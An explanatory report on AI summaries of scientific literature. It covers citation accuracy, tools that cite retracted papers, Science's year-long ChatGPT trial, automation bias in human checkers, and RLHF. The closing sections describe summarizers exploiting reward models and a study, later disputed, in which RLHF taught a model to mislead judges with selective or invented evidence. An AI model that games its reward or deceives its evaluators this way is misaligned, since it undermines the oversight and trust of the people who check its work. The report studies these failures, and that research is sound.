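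The main automated measure of citations, citation F1, combines the share of statements that have adequate support with the share of citations that are relevant, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a system supported 40% of its statements and 40% of its citations were relevant, it would score 40. On computer science questions, OpenScholar's procedure raised GPT-4o's score from 0.1 to 39.5. Even the higher score suggests that this version, which the judges liked best, left many statements without adequate support. Those statements may still have been true, and the judges read answers to a different set of questions. The researchers also report that OpenScholar's citations are about as accurate as those of human experts, so the experts may not score very highly either.

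*LitReview Arena* (2026), however, found that people preferred human drafts of literature reviews to those of two specialized systems, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, on all five dimensions. The gap was smallest for structure, where Open Deep Research scored 1,868.5 and the human drafts 1,880.4. Neither system is OpenScholar, and drafting a review is a bigger task than answering one question. Still, the 70% shouldn't be read as a general verdict on literature reviews. According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), OpenScholar's developers themselves emphasize that systems based on language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

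### No false statements in 75 answers

Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg tested faithfulness one paper at a time. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), they gave four models 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. The models filled in a 77-question form about each paper. Seven experts from the university answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge, with three assigned to each paper.

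The researchers compared 75 of the model's long written answers by hand with the experts' combined answers and with the paper. They looked for omissions (points an expert had made and the model had not), accurate additions, and what they called distortions (hallucinations or misreadings).

| Model | Omissions | Additions that the paper supports | Hallucinations or distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
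| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 62 | 7 |

The zeros are impressive and come from people checking the answers against the papers, but the sample is small. If the true error rate were 4%, a model would still have about a 5% chance of giving 75 independent answers without an error, and these answers weren't independent because they concerned the same 24 papers. The cheaper models did worse. One GPT-5 Nano answer contained the false claim that a study had a critical flaw because it lacked proper controls.

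Most of the omissions are minor. They look alarming because the researchers counted every point that an answer left out and at least one of three experts had mentioned, and the experts often mentioned different points. The serious omissions were in the answers about methods, where the models often failed to comment on the sample size or on possible errors in the paper, which a reader would want to know about before relying on the result.

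The study's broader claim, that GPT-5 was indistinguishable from the experts, rests on weaker evidence. GPT-5 scored how much the written answers, including its own, overlapped. The researchers consider any bias negligible because GPT-5 was scoring similarity rather than choosing a winner, and they checked a subset of its scores. That's reasonable, but a human judge would have been more convincing.

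The two strongest models made false statements in a separate task, which was to find contradictions within each full paper. A human evaluator had found 13. GPT-5 found one of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none. GPT-5 also found five real contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and Gemini found three, but GPT-5 invented or misread two others and Gemini one. When the researchers showed GPT-5 only the relevant sections, it found 12 of the 13, so it could evidently recognize a contradiction but tended to miss one in a long document.

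The Gemini models also overrated the evidence. One paper used public data to compare changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. That kind of comparison can't establish that a virus causes cancer, but the two models scored the paper 8 and 10 out of 10 on criteria for causation. The researchers say the models interpreted the paper correctly but applied the criteria too generously. So a model can describe a study accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion from it, much as the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment did.

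The form may explain much of the good result. It had specific questions and defined criteria, whereas most users simply ask for a summary. An expert typically needed more than two hours per paper, while a model needed minutes. The researchers suggest that experts oversee and validate the models' work instead of doing every assessment themselves.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Journals retract papers whose findings prove unreliable or whose authors have broken the rules, for example by fabricating data. A summary of a retracted paper can match it sentence by sentence and still mislead the reader. Comparing the two won't reveal the problem unless the reader's copy of the paper carries the retraction notice.

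Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer center in New York, tested how three paid research tools handled a retracted paper. The 2021 paper was about tamoxifen and breast cancer that had spread to the brain, and the journal retracted it on 12 May 2025. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports the results.

SciSpace displayed the paper with no warning and offered what appeared to be the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." That was accurate about the PDF but didn't answer the question. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit's summary didn't mention the retraction, although the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the text it was based on.

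The example above covers only one paper, but a newer and larger test had similar results. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of each paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers market as research tools, didn't get all five right for any paper. SciSpace included 8 of the 15 papers in its topic overviews or article lists without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included two.

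A tool got no credit for calling a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction. Ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers on record, so the tools may do even worse on obscure ones. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on databases that their makers don't update often enough, but they didn't test this.

Models that can't go online have even less information about retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 prominent retracted articles, and each model said that more than 80% of them had not been retracted. The models very rarely described an unretracted article as retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok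 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers, so its low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it was being careful.

OpenScholar may have the same weakness. Its developers built its store of papers from an updated version of peS2o, a public collection. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that an earlier version, peS2o v2, contains about 12,200 retracted papers and doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. The survey of evaluations lists peS2o v2 as the collection used in OpenScholar's experiments. Gracia didn't test OpenScholar itself, and retracted papers are a tiny fraction of the tens of millions it can search. His estimate also depends on an AI model's reading of the matches, and he co-founded a company that sells related tools.

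The problem looks fixable. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When each version had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels made the test easy, but the tools have no such labels for retracted papers. Publishers and the Retraction Watch database already list retractions, so developers could have their systems check each paper against those lists before citing it.

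### What a citation lets a reader check

A citation lets a reader check whether the paper exists and whether it supports the sentence, while a summary with no sources gives the reader nowhere to start. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a citation doesn't guarantee support, and concludes that people must check citations claim by claim. That takes longer for a 1,447-word answer than for a 424-word one.

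Retrieval doesn't guarantee that every reference is real either, although UW-Madison Data Science says it does for OpenScholar. Ai2 admits in its post that the model may still cite papers from memory and that some of those papers may not exist. The public demo shows these references without a link, which is a useful warning to readers who know what the missing link means.

Citations are much less help in finding what an answer has left out. In an example from Ai2, OpenScholar answered a question about large AI models for robotics by citing a paper on a model with 307 million parameters, when the largest at the time had 55 billion. Someone who opened that paper would find that it was real and supported OpenScholar's claim, but might never learn about the larger model. OpenScholar also can't retrieve papers behind a paywall, so its answers may be less complete in fields where paywalls are common.

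Labenbacher and colleagues say that a scientist who uses these tools is ultimately responsible for the accuracy of the resulting article. That standard is fair to someone who has access to the journals and the training to judge a paper, but it's much harder to defend for a patient who asks the same tool about tamoxifen. Even a patient who follows every link in SciSpace's answer could be reading the version that the journal withdrew.

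## The press office of Science tests ChatGPT for a year

Writers in the press office of *Science*, who summarize papers for a living, spent a year comparing ChatGPT's summaries with their own. They had just read each paper closely to summarize it, so few people were better placed to judge ChatGPT's version. They concluded that ChatGPT's summaries did not meet their standards and that fixing them wasn't worth the effort.

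The test is weak evidence of how often language models misreport papers. The writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's, they had an interest in the outcome, and their ratings did not measure errors. The test's more lasting contribution is the argument that checking a summary properly requires reading the paper, which is a large part of the work of summarizing it.

### How the team ran the test

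Every Sunday, the Science Press Package team, or SciPak, sends reporters a newsletter with about five briefs on papers from *Science* and its sibling journals. A brief has 250 to 350 words and gives the main finding first, then the background, the methods and a conclusion. The writers avoid words such as "groundbreaking", because all research builds on earlier research.

In December 2023 the team decided to test whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, could write in this style. Abigail Eisenstadt, a senior writer, led the test. In September 2025 she reported in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) that it could not. She explained the details in two interviews, The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* and Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

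Each week the writers nominated two published papers they had already covered, about 64 over the year. They picked papers that contained jargon, involved human subjects, were controversial (one was about Facebook and elections) or were fun. Several of these criteria favour difficult papers, so ChatGPT might have done better on a random sample.

A colleague then gave ChatGPT three prompts for each paper. One asked for a general summary in lay language, one for a precise summary that a high-school reader could follow, and one for a brief that followed SciPak's own outline. The team kept the prompts almost unchanged all year, but eventually told ChatGPT to stop writing "groundbreaking". It never gave ChatGPT a finished brief to imitate. Eisenstadt believes the model was "4.0" throughout, but her interviewer understood from the written report that the team had used several models. None was a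 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

The writer who had covered the paper compared ChatGPT's versions with the published brief and filled in a survey, rating from one to five whether a summary could blend into the press package and whether it was compelling. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that the averages for the year were all between two and three. She called this "not too bad", but said the summaries consistently needed a lot of editing, more than she would bother to do.

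The writers' comments ranged from complaints about style to alarm. One writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper, because the summary was so far off. Another summary brought up bacteria in the brain. More often, the summaries exaggerated a paper's novelty or left out how it fitted into its field. They also described people by their illness, whereas SciPak would write "participants with" the disease.

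The ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, since an accurate summary in the wrong style would score badly on fit. Two of the three prompts didn't specify SciPak's style. If the averages include summaries from those two prompts, they probably understate how well ChatGPT could do with the outline.

### Restating a study and interpreting it

In Eisenstadt's judgment, ChatGPT's main weakness was that it could transcribe studies but not translate them. Transcribing a study involves restating its findings in simpler words. Translating it also involves explaining what the findings mean, which requires a view of what matters to the audience and some knowledge of the surrounding research. When the team asked ChatGPT to cover two studies in one brief, which required finding a shared theme, it wrote about only one of them.

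Her colleague Matthew Wright had given much the same verdict at a conference in November 2024, before the results came out. Roldan reports in *ScienceWriters2024 panel interrogates concerns, potential, and shortfalls of generative artificial intelligence* that the team found ChatGPT could summarize one main finding but fell short when a paper had a complicated method or needed context. Wright quoted Eisenstadt's summary, "It can summarize and it can't synthesize."

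That is no longer true of language models in general. OpenScholar combines findings from many papers, and expert judges liked its answers about as much as those of human experts. But its users supply the question, so the test didn't cover whether it can decide what a reporter would want to know about a paper, as a SciPak writer must.

ChatGPT did much better with reviews, which survey the research on a topic, and with perspectives, in which an expert comments on a field. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that this puzzled her until she realized that a person had already done the translating. A review's author has already chosen what matters and explained how the studies fit together, so a model that only restates the text will also pass on that explanation.

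This is plausible, but reviews may also be easier to summarize because they tend to have less methodological detail for a model to misread and rarely depend on the difference between correlation and causation in a particular dataset. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the summary depends on the reviewer's judgment, and a model that restates a one-sided perspective will produce a one-sided summary.

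### The schizophrenia headline

Eisenstadt's main example of a bad result concerns a *Science Advances* paper on psychiatric disorders and body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that the finding was only a correlation, and she compared the headline to a first-year journalism student's mistake. She said that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation a few times during the test.

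The word "increases" in the headline may be too strong for the method the researchers used, but an editor can't tell that from the summary. Nothing in the headline would make an editor suspicious, because it is clear, plausible and similar to hundreds of other health headlines. Eisenstadt doubted that she would have spotted this herself without reading the whole study, including the methods.

The mistake is less simple than she suggests. Her description closely matches *Evaluating the distinct effects of body mass index at childhood and adulthood* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, September 2024). The paper found that a higher BMI in childhood went with a higher risk of schizophrenia, while a higher BMI in adulthood went with a lower one. But its abstract also claims "a direct causal effect" of childhood BMI on schizophrenia. If this is the paper, ChatGPT probably took the causal claim from the authors.

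They based that claim on Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genes to look for causes without experimentally changing children's weight. People inherit their gene variants more or less at random, and some variants make a high BMI in childhood more likely. If people with those variants also develop schizophrenia more often, BMI may be the reason, because a child's upbringing or family income can't have changed the genes. The inference fails if the same variants affect the brain in some way other than through BMI.

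Science Media Centre Spain's *High body mass index in childhood may be linked to increased risk* (2024) includes comments from two experts who disagreed about how much the method had shown. Mario Gutiérrez-Bedmar, a professor of public health, thought that the results supported the conclusions and that the press release was accurate. Erik Cobo, a statistician, thought that the press release oversold the method by treating it as equivalent to a randomized experiment. He also objected to the word "effects" in the paper's title. *Childhood BMI Linked to Increased Risk for Schizophrenia* (2024), from the news service HealthDay, uses "linked" in its title but opens with the claim that childhood BMI has "a direct and enduring effect" on the risk.

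So ChatGPT's headline was more faithful to the abstract than Eisenstadt's account implies. It changed "BMI" to "obesity", which is narrower, and left out the opposite finding for adults. But an editor who checked the word "increases" against the abstract would probably have approved the word. To object, the editor would have needed to read the methods and know that Mendelian randomization depends on assumptions that may be false.

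Some of what a reader needed wasn't in the abstract. Sormunen, Saarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Body mass index trajectories in childhood and risk for non-affective psychosis* that earlier research had connected being underweight with later schizophrenia. A writer who knew this would have presented the new result more cautiously. This is the kind of context Eisenstadt means by translation, and comparing the summary only with its source would not show that it was missing.

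### What a draft saves

Suppose a writer needs three hours to read a paper and one hour to write the brief. These numbers are invented, since Eisenstadt gives no timings in either interview. If ChatGPT supplies a draft, the writer still has to read the paper, then check the draft against it and fix the mistakes. If checking and fixing take 40 minutes, the draft saves 20 minutes out of four hours, or about 8%. If they take more than an hour, the draft wastes time. People who write 300-word briefs every week are fast at it, so there isn't much writing time to save.

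A missed error could easily cancel out the time saved. Eisenstadt says that it takes a long time to correct published misinformation or to repair a relationship with a reporter who has repeated it. If the draft adds a 1% chance of a mistake that takes 40 hours to put right, it adds an expected 24 minutes of work per brief, more than the 20 minutes saved. Writers also make mistakes without ChatGPT, so only the added risk counts, and nobody measured it. But even a small added risk might lead a press office to reject a tool that is usually right.

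An office could save the three hours by having an editor check the draft before release without reading the paper, but that check could not have caught the schizophrenia headline.

A better model wouldn't necessarily change this. It would leave fewer mistakes to repair, but the writer would still have to read the paper to know whether a draft contained one. The large saving comes only if the office can stop checking every brief, which requires strong evidence of a very low error rate. Grammar Girl discusses a larger study by OpenAI, in which experts graded Claude's work as equal to or better than a professional's 47.5% of the time, across more than 1,300 tasks from many occupations. Eisenstadt was not persuaded, because the rest would still need editing. An editor also wouldn't know in advance which outputs needed it.

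A faster check would weaken the argument more. The scientist who wrote the paper could spot a wrong claim in minutes, without rereading the paper. But the scientists whose work British universities exaggerated in press releases in 2011 had generally approved those releases, and Xiao and colleagues might well have been happy with ChatGPT's headline. Software that links each sentence of a summary to a passage in the paper would also save time, and it should work well for catching invented facts and wrong numbers. It would have been little help with this headline, since a passage in the abstract supports it.

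The argument is weakest when the source is already easy to read. People can read a perspective much faster than a research paper, and they can check a summary of it almost as quickly. Even there, Eisenstadt thinks she would do so much fact-checking that the draft might not be worth the effort. A journalist who tried AI tools on newsroom tasks found a similar divide. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) reports that some tools were good enough to summarize meetings, but the results for research were "a disaster".

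ChatGPT's usefulness also depends on who would otherwise do the writing. A researcher has already read the paper but may be slow or bad at explaining it in plain language, so a draft could save most of the work. ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short summaries of papers for the public. Readers understood the science better from these than from the researchers' own summaries. This doesn't contradict the SciPak result, because professional science writers are much better at writing such summaries than researchers are. An author who can check a draft from memory therefore seems to have more to gain from ChatGPT than a press officer who can't.

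Eisenstadt is more interested in the reverse, where a person writes the piece and then asks a model what its main message is. If the answer is wrong, the piece may be unclear. A mistake by the model would waste a minute of the writer's time and never reach a reporter.

### How far to trust the ratings

The writers knew which summaries ChatGPT had written and were comparing them with their own work. They also had reason to hope that ChatGPT would fail, even though the test put nobody's job at risk. Eisenstadt says she now feels very secure in her job. She acknowledges the writers' bias and says the team ran the test for so long partly to balance it.

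People rate a text lower when they think a machine wrote it. In an experiment described in *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (Princeton CDH, 2025), 556 people compared pairs of texts, sometimes with the human and AI labels switched, and were strongly biased by who they thought the author was. In another experiment, participants rated identical corporate press releases attributed to either a human or an AI. The supposed human author scored 4.40 out of 7 for credibility and the supposed AI author 4.11, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*.

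That gap equals about 0.2 points on SciPak's five-point scale. Adding it back would leave ChatGPT's averages around the middle of the scale at best. But the participants were mostly about 20 years old and had nothing at stake, so the SciPak writers' bias may well have been larger. There is also no baseline, since Eisenstadt doesn't describe anyone rating the human briefs on the same scale, and professional writers might not give each other fives.

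She had a good reason for using these judges. If a summary leaves out the sample size, or the fact that the study was in mice, only someone who has read the paper will notice. Independent judges would have had to read about 64 papers first, and the team was already fitting the test around its weekly deadlines. The work of checking summaries limited the experiment, just as it limits the use of ChatGPT.

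A small blinded test would still have been possible. One SciPak writer could have read ten papers that a colleague had covered, then compared the colleague's summary of each with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The writer might have recognized ChatGPT's style anyway, especially while it still overused the word "groundbreaking".

The age of the models matters more for the ratings than for the argument about cost. The team used simple prompts and 2024 models. A newer model with a few sample briefs to imitate would probably match the house style much better, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a press office would get today. It's less clear that a newer model would have avoided the schizophrenia headline, because the claim was in the abstract and recent models still overstate findings.

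Other organizations have been less cautious. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* gives an estimate for 2024, when SciPak was running its test, though company announcements are not science summaries. The Australian science magazine *Cosmos* published explainers written by AI in August 2024, and Physics World reports that the magazine became the subject of news coverage, even though the text had been fact-checked. SciPak never released ChatGPT's summaries, so no reader could be misled and nobody had to answer for them. SciPak's own briefs name the person who wrote them. For example, *First Editorial of 2026*, a brief about the journal's policy on AI, lists Phelan (2026) as "summary author", so a reporter who finds a mistake knows whose it is.

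Eisenstadt had no plans to repeat the test when The Last Word on Nothing interviewed her. She thought any new version should take about a month, because a year is too long when the models change so fast. The team has also considered asking reporters to compare the two kinds of brief. This would remove the writers' stake in the result, but most reporters wouldn't have read the papers, so they could say which brief they would rather use but not which was right.

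## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

The writers at *Science* had read each paper before they judged ChatGPT's summary of it. Most people who check an automated summary haven't read the original, and experiments suggest that they miss many errors. Typically, researchers plant errors in a machine's output, ask people to check it and count how many they find. In one experiment, crowdworkers found 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. In another, which used summaries, people found 27% of the planted flaws.

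Human checking removes some errors, but it works badly against errors like overgeneralization, where each word looks right but the claim goes too far. The rates are only a rough guide to science summaries, because the experiment on summaries dates from 2022 and used stories and web articles, while the others used emissions tables, mammograms and videos of teaching.

### Guessing who wrote an abstract

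Readers who could recognize a model's writing would know when to be careful. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognize it. Their 69 participants had a background in machine learning, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. The researchers took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and compared three versions of each abstract: the original, one that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote from the rest of the paper, and Llama's rewrite of the original. Each participant rated one version of the abstract for each of three papers, then saw all three versions and picked a favourite. About half the participants knew where each abstract came from, and the rest had to guess.

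The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, compared with about 33 expected from random guessing. Of the 33 abstracts that Llama wrote alone, they recognized only three and credited 20 to a person. One participant praised a Llama abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher". Another blamed a language model for the complicated phrases in an abstract that a person had written.

The guessers did not trust an abstract less when they believed a model had written it. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average trust was 0.44 for abstracts they thought a model had written, 0.32 for those they thought a person had written and 0.19 for those they thought a model had edited, but the differences were not significant. They found the abstracts they attributed to a person concise and engaging, but they may have attributed them to a person because they liked them.

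Knowing the source had more effect. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust, even in abstracts written entirely by Llama. The claim about Llama's abstracts is doubtful, because average trust in them was 0.51 without disclosure and 0.54 with it. Trust rose much more for the human abstracts (0.38 to 0.78) and the edited ones (0.28 to 0.83), so participants may have been reassured to learn that a person was involved.

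The participants never saw the papers and the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether readers notice a false claim. It does suggest that a reader can't rely on style to decide which summaries to check.

Some people can learn to recognize a model's style. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants picked the AI text out of a pair 55.4% of the time, or 65.1% if they were told after each attempt whether they were right. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that five experienced users were highly accurate on whole articles, while other people did about as well as chance. But recognizing that a model wrote a text doesn't reveal its mistakes, and it might discourage readers from looking for them. Some of the doctors in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*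 (2026) treated a lack of mistakes as a sign that a model had written the summary.

### Automation bias in a checking task

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the task needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. An editor with this bias might approve a false sentence in a summary or fail to ask what the summary left out.

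In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether 2,784 American crowdworkers would catch errors in figures attributed to an AI. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models had made with similar tables. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

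The workers' success depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules of the task, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. An overgeneralization in a summary is more like this last type, because all its words may appear in the source and the checker has to understand why the claim is still wrong.

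But the 31% doesn't prove automation bias. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of the workers accepted it, though anyone simply deferring to the AI would have done so. The experiment also had no group that did the task without suggestions, so lack of knowledge may explain many of the missed errors.

Another part of the experiment is better evidence of the bias. A randomly chosen half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through, apparently to save effort. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66%. An editor who has to rewrite every sentence they object to has the same reason not to object. Letting one person flag a sentence and another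 fix it might help.

Workers with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors than sceptical ones. This is only a correlation, but it held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not noticeably improve checking, though it was only £0.75. Showing workers three wrong figures in a row at the start did not help either, even though this might have been expected to make them more careful. Workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and over the whole task they spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones. At 48 seconds a sentence, a ten-sentence summary would take eight minutes to check, not counting the time needed to find the relevant passage for each sentence.

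### Do experts do better?

Crowdworkers have little at stake, so these results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work, whereas several of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task.

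Expertise does not reliably stop people from accepting AI errors, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

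Part of that drop comes from losing a helpful hint, because the comparison is with radiologists who saw correct suggestions, not with radiologists working alone. But very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and it's hard to believe they would have done so badly without it.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the right ones. They caught bigger errors more often, but still only 55% of the ratings that were off by four points.

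The 10% false-alarm rate matters because most sentences in a summary are correct. Suppose an editor with the same rates checks 1,000 sentences, 15 of which contain a hallucination (close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found in clinical summaries). The editor would catch about seven hallucinations and object to about 98 correct sentences. After looking up a dozen objections and finding nothing wrong, many editors would probably stop checking them. Rating a video is very different from checking a sentence, so the real numbers could be better or worse. But any checker who raises false alarms will face this problem when errors are rare.

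Medicine also provides evidence from real summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had three minutes to edit each summary of a patient's stay, some written by a model and some by other physicians. Reviewers of the edited versions thought the model's summaries still contained more invented statements, though most were not severe. They also found the model's summaries at least as complete, concise and coherent, and these had needed less editing. The researchers acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short, but an editor with many summaries to check may not have much longer.

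Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations of newer tools, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists used a medical language model called AMIE. They said 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, and they usually spotted them. The cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

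The checkers in these two cases had an advantage that most editors lack. A clinician who has just seen a patient can compare the note with memory, and a cardiologist has the patient's test results. For a science summary, the paper's author is in that position. *For the record* warns that even clinicians have trouble with omissions, because they have to notice something that isn't on the page.

### Warning labels

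There is little direct evidence on whether a warning label helps people catch errors. The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw the words "according to the AI" every time and still missed most of the errors that required understanding to catch. But the experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison, so the label may have helped a little.

Many people don't notice a label. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when the researchers asked whether their search page had included an AI summary. The label was in small type. Some of them had seen no summary but thought they had, so the share who overlooked a label is uncertain.

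Akpinar and colleagues found a possible benefit of labeling an abstract's source. Participants who didn't know the source tended to comment on signs of authorship, such as robotic phrasing. Those who knew were more likely to complain that an abstract gave no numbers to support its conclusions, which is more useful to notice. This finding is tentative because a language model sorted the comments into themes and one researcher checked the results. A label might get readers thinking about the content, but they would still need the paper and some time to find an error.

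### Training a model to please its judges

People also oversee summaries earlier, when they judge examples during a model's training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed how well this can work for summaries of Reddit posts.

1. A person reads a post and two summaries of it, and picks the better summary. The researchers released a dataset of about 65,000 such comparisons.
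2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each summary a score that predicts these choices. If summaries A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible.
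3. The summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. To stop the summarizer from drifting into strange text, the researchers subtract a penalty, β × log(p/q), where p is the probability that the summarizer now gives to the summary, q is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

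The reward model only imitates the human judges, however, and the summarizer can learn to exploit its mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues relaxed the penalty, the summaries at first improved. With further training, the predicted scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less and less. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

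This makes overlooking an error more harmful in training than in editing. An editor who overlooks a missing qualifier lets one bad sentence through, but if the people who compare summaries regularly do so, the reward model learns to score summaries just as highly without qualifiers, and the summarizer may then drop them from everything it writes. That would fit Peters and Chin-Yee's suspicion about why newer models did worse in their experiment. Judges can read a Reddit post in a minute or so, but few companies would pay someone to spend hours on a scientific paper before each comparison.

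Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to show the method above, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), going wrong. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the output. For the questions, people had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Training barely improved the answers' accuracy, but people approved of them more often. In one version of the test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

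The training behind this result was badly flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. When the researchers supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

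Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead. The original researchers told them that they had limited the reward model's view deliberately, because real judges don't see everything either. That defence is weak, because the original paper presents its setup as standard practice. But the experiment is still informative about what happens when the judge can't see the source, which is roughly the position of someone who rates a science summary without reading the paper.

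The flaw in the training also doesn't affect the results for the untrained model. In the question task, people misjudged 41% to 43% of its answers, when guessing would get about half wrong. The passages averaged around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. People had three minutes, which is far too little time to check an answer properly against a source that long.

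### Critiques written by a model

A model might point out errors that people don't have time to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their labelers read a summary that answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was, and listed every flaw they could find. Sometimes they also saw eight critiques from a model. A useful critique might be that the summary describes a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game.

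People had written some of the summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. Using the critiques took little extra time, most of which they spent writing down the additional flaws. Labelers also found something wrong with 54% of ordinary model-written summaries on their own and 78% with the critiques.

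Labelers don't seem to have become much less careful when the model assisted them. The people who had written the trap summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it. Assisted labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, which on its own could suggest automation bias, with labelers accepting whatever the model suggested.

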